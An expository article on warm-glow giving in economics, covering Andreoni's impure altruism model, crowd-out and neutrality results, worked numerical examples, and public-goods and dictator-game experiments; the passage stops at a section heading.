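# Warm-glow giving: whether people value the act of giving itself, and how experiments separate this from altruism

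## What warm glow is, and why altruism alone did not fit the facts

Warm glow is economists' name for whatever a giver gains from the act of giving itself, apart from the good the gift does. The American economist James Andreoni named the idea and developed its standard model in *Giving with Impure Altruism* (1989) and *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990). Economists before him had mostly treated donors as caring about what a charity can do with its money, whoever the money comes from, but some of the predictions that follow from this assumption are false.

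Suppose a woman sends $50 to her town's food bank every December. One year a neighbour promises to make up the difference if she gives less, and she is certain he will. If she sends $20, he will send $30, so the food bank will still get $50. If all she wants is for people to eat, she has no reason to give. If she sends a cheque anyway, something about sending it herself matters to her. Much of the experimental work on warm glow gives people a version of this choice with real money.

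### Utility, public goods and kinds of giver

Economists discuss such choices in terms of utility, which is a ranking of outcomes. An outcome has higher utility for someone if she would pick it over the alternative, whether or not she would enjoy it more. A man who gives out of duty and takes no pleasure in it still ranks giving above keeping the money.

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, tested whether generous choices are orderly enough to form a ranking. They asked people to divide money with an anonymous stranger several times, varying the sum and the cost of passing on a dollar. A person with a stable ranking should not choose one division over another and then reverse that choice when both are available again. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reports that most participants were consistent in this sense. Economists can therefore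 include a taste for giving in a utility function, much as they would a taste for bread. Showing that giving is also pleasant requires separate evidence.

A public good benefits everyone in a group, regardless of who paid for it, and one person's enjoyment of it doesn't leave less for the rest. Street lighting is the usual example. Feeding the hungry can also be a public good. Only the recipients eat a food bank's meals, but if a hundred townspeople all want the hungry fed, each meal satisfies that wish for all hundred, including those who gave nothing. Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, made the general point that once people care about each other's welfare, that welfare is itself a public good, and the temptation to let others pay for it (to "free ride") returns.

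A pure altruist cares only about their own consumption and the total the recipient gets, whoever pays for it. A grandfather is a pure altruist about his granddaughter's school trip if he wants it paid for and is just as content if her aunt pays. Someone motivated purely by warm glow cares only about their own consumption and the size of their own gift, like a man who drops $5 into every collecting tin he passes and never asks how the appeal is going. An impure altruist cares about both the recipient's total and their own gift, as well as their own consumption. The food-bank donor would be an impure altruist if she cut her gift to $20 on hearing her neighbour's offer but could not bring herself to stop giving.

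"Pure" is a technical term here and does not imply praise. Altruism has a looser meaning in ordinary speech, and Andreoni and his co-authors borrow the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition of it as a willingness to act in consideration of other people's interests without needing ulterior motives. They add that experimenters can study altruism in this sense only by elimination, removing one ulterior motive after another and seeing what giving remains.

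### Two games and a precaution

Most of this work uses two games, which participants play for real money.

In a dictator game, one person decides how to split a sum with a recipient, who has no say. It is based on the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject the split and leave both players with nothing. People make decent offers in the ultimatum game, but perhaps only because they fear rejection, so in 1994 Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games. In the dictator game, the most common choice was to keep everything. Still, according to Andreoni and colleagues' summary of the evidence, people on average gave away about 25 per cent of the money the experimenter had given them. In many later versions, the recipient is a charity.

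In a public goods game, each member of a group chooses how many tokens to keep and how many to put into a pool that pays every member. Suppose four people have ten tokens each, a kept token is worth $1, and a token in the pool pays 50 cents to each of the four. Contributing a token earns the group $2, but the contributor gives up $1 and gets only 50 cents back, so she earns more by keeping it whatever the others do. Each person earns $10 if everyone keeps all their tokens and $20 if everyone contributes them all. A lone free rider among three full contributors earns the most, $25. If people want only money, the only Nash equilibrium is therefore that nobody contributes. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing her own choice while the others keep to theirs.

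Real players contribute well above zero on average, even when the groups change from round to round, so hope of repayment can explain little of their giving. But zero is also the lowest contribution possible, so any mistake looks like kindness. Andreoni and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which Andreoni paid some players according to their rank in earnings instead of the earnings themselves. One player's gain was then another's loss, so even someone who cared about the others as much as about herself had no reason to contribute. Whatever these players still contributed is a measure of confusion. By this measure, about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they could free ride and gave anyway.

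The standard game is also no use for studying how gifts fall when someone else pays, because the predicted gift is already zero. Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, therefore built a version with three players and seven tokens each. Its payoff table makes three tokens the best choice for a player whose partners also play three, while the group would do best if everyone played six. Because the predicted gift starts at three, an experimenter can observe it fall.

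The precaution is the double-blind procedure, under which nobody, including the researcher, can connect a choice with the person who made it. Ordinary anonymity hides a dictator from the recipient but not from the researcher, so someone who would rather keep the money may give to avoid looking mean. When Hoffman and colleagues used an elaborate double-blind procedure in 1994, giving in the dictator game fell to about 10 per cent of the endowment. Bolton, Katok and Zwick objected in 1998 that so much secrecy makes participants doubt whether the money will reach anyone, which gives them less reason to send it. A year later, Bohnet and Frey again found average giving of 25 per cent in their own anonymous sessions. The double-blind procedure removes the motive to look good to the researcher but may also affect other motives, so the drop from 25 to 10 per cent may not measure only the giving that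 people do for show.

### Neutrality

Economists introduced warm glow to correct a theory of altruism whose formal models began with Gary Becker's article "A Theory of Social Interactions" (1974). In these models, a donor's utility depends on how well the recipient does, and her gift matters to her only because it helps. She therefore gives less when others give more, since their gifts have already met part of the need.

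Peter Warr showed in 1983 that, under pure altruism, moving money between givers does not change the total they give. Russell Roberts applied the same reasoning to government grants a year later. Suppose that Ann gives a food bank $300 a year, Ben gives it $200, and both are pure altruists. If the government moves $100 from Ann to Ben, Ann can cut her gift to $200 and Ben can raise his to $300. The food bank still gets $500, and each of them has as much left to spend as before. They were content with this outcome before the transfer, so they have no reason to change it now. Similarly, if the government taxes each of them $50 and gives the $100 to the food bank, each cuts their gift by $50 and the total stays at $500. Both results are called neutrality. Crowd-out is the amount by which a person cuts her gift for each dollar the government takes from her in tax and gives to the cause. Here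 it is complete, at one dollar.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed that the exact offset holds under very weak assumptions about tastes, for any small redistribution among people who already give. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, set out the limits of this result. The offset fails if the government takes $400 from Ann, because she has only a $300 gift to cut. It also fails if the government taxes someone who gives nothing.

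Andreoni was a doctoral student at Michigan while his teachers were working on this. Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) recall in *Guest editor's introduction* that Bergstrom and Varian supervised his dissertation and Blume sat on the committee. They also list other surprising results from the 1986 paper: redistribution that makes incomes more equal can reduce total giving, and givers with identical tastes all end up with the same private consumption, however unequal their incomes. Bernheim (1986) extended the earlier results and concluded that the assumption behind them, that people care about their own contributions only through the total, has untenable implications. In 1988 he and Kyle Bagwell showed that, once public goods within families enter the model, every tax, subsidy and transfer can be neutral. Few economists believed that of any actual government. The logic was sound, so the assumption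 about motives became suspect.

### The puzzle of the large economy

The result about equal consumption leads to a testable prediction. If all givers with the same tastes keep the same amount for themselves, there must be a threshold income below which people give nothing and above which they give away the whole excess. With a threshold of $80,000, someone with an income of $90,000 would give $10,000 and someone with $79,000 would give nothing. As the population grows, more people have incomes above the threshold and total giving rises. Each giver then sees that the cause is better funded and prefers to keep more for herself, so the threshold rises and the less rich givers stop contributing. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that the fraction of people who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows.

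According to Andreoni (2007), in *Charitable Giving*, almost 70 per cent of American households report giving to charity, and donations in 2005 came to more than $260 billion, about 1.9 per cent of personal income. Living individuals gave 77 per cent of that total, far more than foundations, bequests or companies. Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, write that under pure altruism only "a sliver of the population" should be giving.

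Not every household in that 70 per cent is a counterexample to the theory. Religious organisations receive about 35 per cent of private giving in the United States, and a congregation may be a small group whose members use what they pay for. But the theory must also explain gifts to National Public Radio and the American Red Cross, which Andreoni cited in 1993, where a small donor can hardly believe that the total depends on her.

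Early estimates from field data also counted against complete crowd-out, finding that private gifts fell by only 5 to 28 cents for each dollar of government grants. This evidence is weaker than the evidence of mass giving. As Andreoni conceded, nobody can tell from such data whether gifts fall so little because donors value giving or because of some feature of real institutions that the model leaves out.

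### Rivals and forerunners

By the mid-1980s several economists had concluded that something besides altruism motivated giving, but they disagreed about what it was. Howard Margolis proposed in 1982 that each person has two utility functions, one for her own interest and one for the good of her group, and divides her resources between them according to a sense of fair shares. Sugden objected that if her group-interested side were impartial, it should put all its money where it does most good, probably into a single humanitarian charity. It would have no reason to favour the playgroup her own children attend.

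Sugden's alternative was a morality of cooperation, in which people pursue their own interests but follow a rule he called the principle of reciprocity. The rule applies when you belong to a group whose efforts benefit you. If every other member gives at least a certain amount, and the single amount you would most like everyone to give, yourself included, is at least that high, you owe at least what they give. For example, if all your colleagues have put £5 towards the office Christmas party, and you would have liked everybody to put in £5 or more, you owe £5. If none of them has paid, you owe nothing, and the party may never happen even though everyone wants it.

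This theory differs from the others in what it predicts, and experimenters can observe the difference. If the colleagues raise their contributions from £5 to £6, a pure altruist gives less, because the party needs her money less. Someone with pure warm glow gives the same amount, and Sugden's reciprocator may go up to £6 too. His theory can also explain why voluntary effort sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails completely, which few theories of the time could do.

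Sugden's principle fits large charities less well. It creates duties only towards groups from which the giver benefits, so it does not explain why people in rich countries pay for famine relief abroad. Sugden also expected that hardly anyone would give much more than the rest, but Andreoni and Payne describe a pattern in which many people give a little and a few give a great deal. This second mismatch is not decisive, because Sugden allowed that people might measure effort as a share of income, and his prediction concerned gifts to one public good, not to charity as a whole.

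Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler took a different approach in "Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods" (1984), as did Richard Steinberg in 1987. They kept utility maximisation but assumed that a giver's own contribution brings her some private benefit as well as the public one. Andreoni and Payne identify both works as forerunners of warm glow. Sugden had argued that as long as people maximise utility, the free-rider problem will remain, however altruistic their preferences. That is true if people care only about how others fare, but not if they also care about what they themselves do.

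### What Andreoni added

Andreoni turned this idea into a general model of giving in 1989. In the model, a person cares about her own consumption, the total the charity receives, and the size of her own gift. Her gift therefore counts twice, once as part of the total and once for itself. She is a pure altruist if she values her gift only for what it adds to the total, and she is motivated purely by warm glow if she doesn't care about the total at all. Once her own gift matters to her for itself, a dollar from the government is no longer a perfect substitute for a dollar she gives. If the government taxes her a dollar to fund the charity, she cuts her gift by less than a dollar, and the total goes up.

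He extended the argument to public debt, where economists had a similar neutrality result called Ricardian equivalence. Parents who care only about how well off their children will be should respond to government borrowing by leaving larger bequests to cover the taxes that will repay it, so the borrowing changes nothing. But if parents also value the bequest as their own gift, they do not fully offset the debt, and the borrowing can stimulate the economy.

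In the 1990 paper, Andreoni applied the model to charity in more detail. He worked out when neutrality would still hold, asked how a government should tax donations, and calibrated the model to existing estimates to try out policies. He also showed that redistribution matters in this model, because a transfer from less altruistic people to more altruistic ones raises the total.

The model deliberately leaves open why one's own gift should matter. Social pressure, guilt and sympathy all appear in the 1990 abstract alongside "warm glow", and Andreoni and Payne explain that the name is slightly mocking on purpose, as a reminder that it labels a black box. This is convenient for theorists, because any of these motives breaks neutrality in the same way, but it makes experiments harder. Another difficulty is that altruism and warm glow probably go together. Andreoni and colleagues think it most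 likely that the more a person wants to act unselfishly, the more satisfaction she gets from having done so. If they are right, an experiment that makes a gift useless to the charity may also remove some of the warm glow it was meant to isolate.

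## Writing down the model and deriving its predictions

Andreoni's model describes a donor's choice with three quantities: her own consumption x, her gift g, and the total the recipient gets, G. Her utility is U(x, G, g), and it rises with each of the three. She has an income w after tax, which she splits between consumption and the gift. The charity also receives giving by others. Call this R, for the rest of the charity's money, including any government grant. She then faces two constraints:

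x + g = w

G = g + R

She chooses g and takes R as fixed, just as players in a Nash equilibrium take each other's choices as fixed.

If g matters to her only through the total, her utility is U(x, G) and she is a pure altruist. If the total doesn't matter to her, her utility is U(x, g) and she has pure warm glow. Andreoni suggested calling preferences of the form U(x, g) "egoistic", according to *Impure Altruism and Warm Glow*, an entry in EconPort's online handbook of experimental economics. The word suits some of these donors better than others, since a man who gives a tenth of his income because his church requires it, and never asks where the money goes, also has the utility function U(x, g), even if he finds the duty a burden.

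The donor's neighbour keeps the food bank's total, G, at $50 whatever she gives, so only a utility function that includes her own gift, g, can explain why she donates.

### The best gift and the two income effects

Suppose that she considers giving one more dollar. Her consumption falls by a dollar, while the total and her own gift each rise by a dollar. If she has already chosen her best gift, the loss and the gains must be equal at the margin, because otherwise she could do better by giving a little more or a little less. This is the first-order condition:

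∂U/∂x = ∂U/∂G + ∂U/∂g

Each term is a marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of one thing with the other two held fixed. For a pure altruist the last term is zero, and for someone with pure warm glow the middle term is zero. The condition applies only to people who give something. If the left side is larger even at a gift of zero, the person gives nothing.

Adding R to both sides of her budget gives x + G = w + R. Economists call w + R her social income. It is as if she owned the others' gifts as well as her own money and bought the total G out of the combined sum, except that she cannot take the others' gifts back. Neutrality holds because the total a pure altruist wants depends only on her social income. She wants the same total whether she has $40 and others have given $10, or she has $39 and others have given $11.

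An impure altruist also cares how her social income divides between her own money and other people's gifts, because she gets no warm glow from what others gave. Her preferred total therefore depends on two things:

G = q(w + R, R)

Her gift is whatever that total requires beyond R, so g = q(w + R, R) − R.

Let q1 be the increase in her preferred total when social income rises by a dollar and R stays the same, as happens when her own income rises by a dollar. Let q2 be the increase when R rises by a dollar and social income stays the same, as happens when others give a dollar more and her own income falls by a dollar. If others give a dollar more and her own income does not change, social income and R both rise by a dollar, so her preferred total rises by q1 + q2. Economists usually assume that consumption and warm glow are normal goods, meaning that people want more of them as they get richer.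 Under that assumption, q1 and q2 are both positive for an impure altruist and add up to less than one.

To see why q2 should be positive, suppose the government moves a dollar from her to the charity and she cuts her gift by exactly a dollar. Her consumption and the total are back where they started, but her own gift is smaller, so giving another dollar is worth more to her. She therefore cuts her gift by a little less than a dollar, and the total ends up higher.

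Both kinds of crowd-out follow from these definitions:

- If R rises by a dollar at no cost to her, the total rises by q1 + q2. Her gift falls by the rest of the dollar, so unfunded crowd-out is 1 − q1 − q2.
- If the dollar comes from her in tax, her social income does not change and the total rises by only q2. Crowd-out is therefore 1 − q2.

The difference between them is q1, the part of the fall that occurs simply because the tax has made her poorer.

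For a pure altruist, q2 is zero, so crowd-out is a full dollar and unfunded crowd-out is 1 − q1. A person motivated only by warm glow ignores what others give, so an extra dollar from them raises the total by a dollar. This means that q1 + q2 = 1 and her unfunded crowd-out is zero. She cuts her gift by q1 for each dollar the government taxes her.

Andreoni's altruism coefficient combines the two income effects in one number:

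altruism coefficient = q1 / (q1 + q2)

The coefficient compares how much an extra dollar of her own income and an extra dollar given by others would each add to the total she wants. A pure altruist treats the two dollars alike, so her coefficient is 1. For pure warm glow, the coefficient is q1, the share of an extra dollar of income that she would give away, rather than 0. The coefficient describes her responses at one level of income and of giving by others, unlike the altruism weight α in the next example, which is a fixed feature of her tastes.

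### A one-dollar tax on three givers

To get actual numbers out of the model, one has to choose a function. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard form in economics:

U = (1 − α − β) ln x + α ln G + β ln g

Because the terms are logarithmic, each extra dollar in any of them adds less utility than the one before. The marginal utility of the total, for example, is α/G, so it halves when the total doubles.

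Take a donor with α = 0.40 and β = 0.10, who has $40 and whose charity gets $10 from others. Her first-order condition is

0.5/(40 − g) = 0.4/(10 + g) + 0.1/g

Multiplying out gives g² − 14g − 40 = 0, and the positive solution is g = 7 + √89, or about $16.43. She keeps $23.57 and the charity gets $26.43.

Now the government takes $1 from her and passes it to the charity, so that she has $39 and others have given $11. The equation becomes g² − 12.9g − 42.9 = 0, and her gift falls to about $15.64. She gives 79 cents less, so crowd-out is about 79 per cent and the charity receives 21 cents more.

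Changing one thing at a time splits those 79 cents into two parts. If the government took her dollar and spent it on something unrelated, she would give about $15.95, which is 49 cents less than at first. If the charity received a dollar from elsewhere and she kept her $40, she would give about $16.13, or 31 cents less. Up to rounding, the two drops add up to the effect of the tax-funded grant. So q1 is about 0.49 and unfunded crowd-out is about 0.31. Subtracting both from 1 gives a q2 of about 0.20. Her altruism coefficient is about 0.71.

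For comparison, a pure altruist with this function, α = 0.50 and β = 0 wants the total to be half her social income of $50, so she gives $15 to bring it to $25. After the tax, her social income is still $50 and she still wants a total of $25, but others have now given $11, so she gives $14.

Finally, someone with α = 0 and β = 0.80 gives 80 per cent of whatever she has, which is $32 before the tax and $31.20 after it. Her gift falls by 80 cents only because she has a dollar less, regardless of the charity's needs.

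| Giver | α | β | Gift before the tax | Gift after the tax | Crowd-out | Unfunded crowd-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruism | 0.50 | 0 | $15.00 | $14.00 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Impure altruism | 0.40 | 0.10 | $16.43 | $15.64 | $0.79 | $0.31 |
| Pure warm glow | 0 | 0.80 | $32.00 | $31.20 | $0.80 | $0 |

The impure altruist and the woman with pure warm glow respond almost identically to the tax, so we cannot infer the weights from a single crowd-out figure. They respond quite differently, however, to an extra dollar that costs them nothing.

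The Cobb-Douglas form is convenient, but it can describe people who never give only if their β is exactly zero. The marginal utility of a donor's own gift is β/g, which grows without limit as the gift approaches zero, so anyone with a positive β, however small, will give something.

### Grants, transfers, subsidies and debt

When there are several donors, each donor's gift adds to the total that the others respond to. A policy therefore leads donors to adjust to one another's gifts, and its final effect depends on all these adjustments together. Ribar and Wilhelm (2002), in *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior*, add up these adjustments for any number of donors.

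For any one donor, giving by others is the total minus her own gift. Substituting this into her demand for the total and solving for the change in her gift gives

change in g = a × (change in her income) − c × (change in G)

Here a is her altruism coefficient and c is (1 − q1 − q2)/(q1 + q2), which measures how strongly she cuts back as the total rises. Adding up these changes for all donors, and then adding the government's grant, gives

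change in G = (grant + sum of a × change in income) / (1 + sum of c)

The equation holds for small changes, provided the same people keep giving. Andreoni's conclusions about grants and transfers follow from it.

When the government funds a grant by taxing donors, each dollar of tax adds 1 to the numerator through the grant and subtracts the taxpayer's altruism coefficient from it. The total rises unless every taxpayer has a coefficient of 1, meaning they are all pure altruists at the margin.

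When the government moves a dollar from one donor to another, the numerator is the receiver's altruism coefficient minus the payer's. Total giving rises if the receiver is more altruistic than the payer and falls if the receiver is less altruistic. If their coefficients are equal, the total doesn't change, so such a transfer can be neutral even when donors feel warm glow.

Suppose Carla and Dan each have $100. Carla is a pure altruist with α = 0.50, and Dan is motivated only by warm glow, with β = 0.20. Dan gives $20 regardless of how much the charity receives from others. Carla wants the charity to receive half of $120 (her $100 plus Dan's $20), so she gives $40 to bring the total to $60.

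If the government takes $10 from Dan and gives it to Carla, Dan cuts his gift by only $2, to $18. Carla now has $110, so her social income is $128, and she raises the total to $64 by giving $46. That is $6 more than she gave before, partly to make up for Dan's smaller gift. Moving $10 from Carla to Dan instead lowers the total to $56.

The effect of a grant to the charity also depends on who pays for it. A $10 grant funded by a tax on Carla leaves the charity's total unchanged, because she cuts her gift from $40 to $30. The same grant funded by a tax on Dan raises the total by $4, because he gives $2 less and Carla, seeing that the charity is better funded, gives $4 less.

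Andreoni counted the neutrality of subsidies among the pure model's implausible predictions. This neutrality depends on how the subsidy is funded. Suppose the government collects a fixed sum in taxes, refunds donors 25 cents for each dollar they give, and passes the rest to the charity. A donor who gives $1 pays 75 cents after the refund, but the government has 25 cents less to pass on, so the charity gains only 75 cents. A pure altruist still pays one dollar for every dollar she adds to the total, so the subsidy gives her no reason to change what she does.

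If she gets warm glow from the whole dollar on the cheque, a dollar's worth of warm glow now costs her 75 cents, so she writes larger cheques. The charity gains only if they grow enough to raise her total cost after the refund. With the logarithmic function above, that cost stays the same, so the total the charity receives does not change. If her warm glow comes only from the 75 cents she gives up, the subsidy is neutral again.

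Andreoni's result about government debt follows from the same equations. Let x be a parent's consumption, g the bequest, and R what the child will have from other sources after tax. Suppose the government borrows a dollar, gives it to the parent, and later taxes the child to repay it (ignoring interest). This raises the parent's income by a dollar and lowers R by a dollar, the reverse of the tax-funded grant. A purely altruistic parent adds the whole dollar to the bequest. A parent with the preferences and amounts from the worked example would add about 81 cents and spend the rest, leaving the child about 19 cents poorer.

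These results concern what people do and how much the charity or the child receives. Whether a government should also count the donors' warm glow as a benefit is a separate question.

### What happens when others give a great deal

In the worked example, the donor's charity got $10 from others. If it got $100, she would give $8.28 instead of $16.43. She would also respond much less to a small change in others' giving, with crowd-out of about 27 per cent and unfunded crowd-out of less than 2 per cent. Her tastes are the same, with α still four times β, but an extra dollar adds little to a charity that already has over $100, so altruism barely affects whether she gives another dollar.

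This is easy to see when utility is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of one term for consumption, one for the total and one for her own gift, as in the Cobb-Douglas function. Each term's marginal utility falls at some rate as its quantity grows. In the sum of these three rates, q1 is the share from consumption, q2 is the share from her own gift, and unfunded crowd-out is the share from the total. In the example with $10 from others, the shares are 49, 20 and 31 per cent. As others give more, the marginal utility of the total flattens out near zero, so the total's share shrinks and q1 + q2 approaches 1, its value for someone with pure warm glow.

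Ribar and Wilhelm proved that this happens for a wide class of utility functions, including non-separable ones. Their main condition is that warm glow alone makes the first dollar of her gift worth more to her than keeping it, by at least some fixed margin, however much others give. They also need some technical conditions and concave utility, which roughly means that further amounts add less and less. The need must also stay the same, because if others give more in response to a spreading famine, an extra dollar may be worth as much as ever.

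As giving by others grows without limit, the gift of the donor in the example approaches $6.67, the amount she would give if she ignored the total. Unfunded crowd-out falls to zero, but crowd-out from a tax-funded grant approaches q1, about 17 per cent for her, because the tax still makes her poorer. The pure altruist with α = 0.50, by contrast, stops giving once others have given $40. Warm glow can therefore explain why millions of people keep giving to causes that are already large.

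The result is harder to prove for a whole population than for one person, because adding donors has two opposite effects. Suppose 100 identical donors would each cut their gift by only 1 cent for every extra dollar given by others. When the government adds a dollar that costs them nothing, each gives slightly less, and together they offset about half of it. Many more donors would offset nearly all of it if each still responded as strongly. But more donors also give a larger total, which weakens each donor's response. If each donor's response shrinks faster than the number of donors grows, crowd-out from a grant that costs the donors nothing disappears. If it shrinks more slowly, crowd-out becomes complete. Crowd-out ends up in between only if the two rates match exactly.

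With the Cobb-Douglas function, each donor's response shrinks with the square of the number of donors, so crowd-out disappears as that number grows. Ribar and Wilhelm calculated how quickly this happens, using an altruism weight of 0.09 and a warm-glow weight of 0.01. Crowd-out from a tax-funded grant was 70 per cent with one donor, 37 per cent with ten, 15 per cent with fifty and 9 per cent with a hundred. These figures depend on the incomes and grants they assumed, but a hundred donors is a small number for a national charity.

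They also give an example in which the opposite happens. If utility depends on consumption and on the sum G + g, a dollar of the total is a perfect substitute for a dollar of the donor's own gift. Her warm glow then diminishes as the charity receives more money, and crowd-out becomes complete as the number of donors grows.

The limit result may explain why laboratory experiments, which use small groups, had found much more crowd-out than field studies of large charities, since the same people could produce both findings. Ribar and Wilhelm say that their data do not test this explanation directly. But the limit result does mean that low crowd-out at a large charity is poor evidence that its donors don't care about the cause, because they may care a good deal and still see that one more dollar will make hardly any difference.

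### Is the extra term an explanation?

A critic could fairly object that putting g into the utility function names a motive without explaining it. If economists may add a new taste whenever people do something unexpected, they can account for any behaviour after the fact. For example, they could explain why a man cycles to work when the bus is quicker and cheaper by saying he has a taste for cycling. Incomplete crowd-out does little to answer this objection, because it was one of the facts the model was meant to accommodate.

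Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues acknowledge that without restrictions on preferences, the model has no testable predictions beyond the assumption that q2 is positive. If consumption and giving need not be normal goods, it allows people to give more when others give more, or to cut their gifts by more than a dollar for each dollar others add.

But a fairly mild restriction yields a testable prediction. Suppose that utility is additively separable and that each marginal utility falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. If others give more while the donor's income stays the same, she gives less, and at this smaller gift the marginal utility of giving falls faster. Her consumption and the charity's total both rise, so their marginal utilities fall more slowly. The rate for her own gift is therefore a larger share of the sum of the three rates. That share is q2, and crowd-out is 1 −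 q2, so crowd-out must shrink as giving by others grows. Under pure altruism, crowd-out stays at a full dollar as long as she gives anything.

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that no evidence for falling crowd-out existed when Andreoni proposed the model, so he could not have designed it to fit such evidence. Experimenters can test for falling crowd-out by measuring crowd-out when others give little and when they give a lot. If it did not fall, either warm glow or the assumption of separability would have to be rejected, and the experiment alone could not show which. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues defend separability on the grounds that earlier empirical work also assumed it, and that other utility functions behave as if they were separable once others give enough.

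This answers the objection that the model can fit any data, but the model still doesn't explain why people give. Two donors with the same q1 and q2 respond to a small tax or grant in the same way, whatever their reasons for giving. To tell their motives apart, an experimenter has to change something other than the money, such as whether anyone is watching.

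## Measuring how far gifts fall when others give more

The standard test for pure altruism copies the tax-funded grant. An experimenter lets one group of participants give freely, takes a fixed sum from another group and passes it to the recipient, and then compares the two groups' voluntary gifts. Researchers test the hypothesis of complete crowd-out, in which voluntary gifts fall by the full amount of the tax. If gifts fall by clearly less, at least some participants are not pure altruists. If the difference between the tax and the fall in gifts is too small to detect, the data are consistent with pure altruism, but a small or noisy experiment can produce the same result even when some participants are not pure altruists.

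### A two-token tax

Andreoni ran this test in 1993 with his three-player, seven-token game, in which the equilibrium gift was three tokens. Players read their earnings from a printed table. If everyone gave three tokens, each earned 61 cents. If everyone gave six, each earned $1.09, but a player who gave nothing while the other two gave six earned $2.10. Andreoni calculated the table from a Cobb-Douglas function of the tokens a player kept and the total the group gave. A player who wanted only money therefore faced the same choice as a pure altruist deciding how much to donate.

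For the taxed groups, he removed the part of the table where anyone gives fewer than two tokens and renumbered the remaining choices from zero, so each player had in effect already paid two tokens and had five left. The equilibrium voluntary gift was now one token, or three including the tax. Under complete crowd-out, each player's voluntary gift would fall by two tokens and the group's total would stay the same.

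The participants were 108 economics students who had never been in such an experiment. They played 20 rounds, changing partners every four, and never learned who their partners were. Without the tax, players gave 2.78 tokens on average. With the two-token tax, they contributed 3.35 on average, including 1.35 given voluntarily. Voluntary gifts therefore fell by 1.43 tokens, a crowd-out of 71.5 per cent of the tax.

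A smaller table might change people's choices for reasons unrelated to the tax. For example, players who are unsure may pick a number near the middle, which is three or four tokens in the full table but four or five, counting the tax, in the smaller one. Andreoni therefore gave 18 players the full-sized table with the unavailable cells left blank, and told them they had to give at least two tokens. They averaged 3.35 tokens, exactly as much as the taxed players. Another 18 saw the taxed table with extra rows and columns that made it as complicated as the original, and averaged 3.50.

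A harder problem is that players cannot give less than zero. A player who would have given one token or none without the tax ends up contributing two with it. In the untaxed groups, about 9 per cent of choices were zero and 7 per cent were one. Raising all of these to two would increase the average by a quarter of a token, nearly half of the gap between the groups. But this would not explain why taxed players gave four tokens or more in 39 per cent of their choices, compared with 26 per cent for untaxed players. The tax did make people more cooperative, though by less than the averages suggest.

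The reason is less clear. Andreoni suggested that people who enjoy giving also dislike being taken advantage of, and that the tax reassures them because their partners must put in at least two tokens. The economist Vernon Smith pointed out to him that players would behave the same way without warm glow if they wanted the higher earnings from cooperation and were afraid of being the only one to cooperate. The timing of the gifts gives Smith's explanation some support. Crowd-out was about 67 per cent in the first three rounds with each set of partners and 84 per cent in the last round, when giving could no longer encourage others to give in return.

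Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, made a more basic objection. Andreoni's table represents a pure altruist's preferences only if the players care about nothing but their own money. If they also care about one another's earnings, they are playing a different game. Bolton and Katok describe purely altruistic players who could reach an equilibrium with everyone voluntarily giving three, four or five tokens, with or without a tax. Voluntary gifts could therefore be two tokens lower with a tax, two tokens higher or unchanged, depending on which equilibrium each group settles on, even though none of these players would feel any warm glow.

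### Two starting splits

Bolton and Katok avoided this difficulty by using a dictator game, where the giver doesn't have to guess what other players will do. Some students at Penn State University started with $18 while an anonymous fellow student had $2. Others started with $15 while the recipient had $5, as if $3 had been taxed from the giver and passed to the recipient. A pure altruist who would give $8 when starting with $18 should give $5 when starting with $15, and one who would give less than $3 should now give nothing.

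The average gift fell by only 86 cents, from $3.48 to $2.62. In both versions many people gave nothing, and the most common gift among those who gave left both students with $10. Those who split equally cut their gifts by exactly $3, so the incomplete crowd-out came from everyone else.

The statistical evidence was modest. In the main sessions, students made their choices before a coin toss decided which ones would count. Using these sessions alone, Bolton and Katok could not reject complete crowd-out (p = 0.11). They had also run sessions with the $15 split in which the toss came first. Giving was similar in those sessions, so they combined the two sets, and the one-sided p-value fell to 0.045.

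Bolton and Katok put crowd-out at 73.7 per cent. *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2011) describes the same result as a fall of 29 per cent, which is the 86-cent drop in the average gift divided by the $3 tax. The figures differ because Bolton and Katok's method counts someone who would never give anything as fully crowded out. Of the 42 dictators who started with $18, 18 kept it all, and people like them have no gift to cut. Bolton and Katok took $3 off each gift in the $18 version, or the whole gift if it was smaller, to predict an average of about $1.83 under full crowd-out. The actual average of $2.62 was higher by 79 cents, or 26 per cent of the tax, so they counted the remaining 74 per cent as crowded out.

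Konow (2006), in *Mixed Feelings*, reanalysed the data again, leaving out the share of dictators who gave nothing under either split. The average gift among the others fell from $6.08 to $4.65, a crowd-out of 48 per cent. This estimate comes closest to the quantity in Andreoni's model, which predicts a response only from people who give something. Konow's tests also reject complete crowd-out more strongly than the original tests.

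The close match between Andreoni's 71.5 per cent and Bolton and Katok's 73.7 per cent is therefore a coincidence, as Bolton and Katok themselves warned it might be. When the same method is used for both experiments, the results move apart:

| Method of counting | Andreoni | Bolton and Katok |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average gift of all participants | 71.5% | 29% |
| Non-givers counted as fully crowded out | 84% | 74% |
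| Persistent non-givers left out | not calculated | 48% |

Bolton and Katok also found that the wording of the task affected giving. In an earlier experiment with students from the same university, they had called the task a game between Player A and Player B. This time they called it a distribution task and said that the money was "provisionally distributed". People gave far more, though the sums were practically the same. Pure altruism cannot explain this, because the possible outcomes did not change. Adding warm glow to the utility function doesn't help, because the gifts people could choose from were the same too. Bolton and Katok thought that the wording changed what people felt obliged to do, and that warm glow might be the relief of having met an obligation.

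### Repeating the test, and removing the tax

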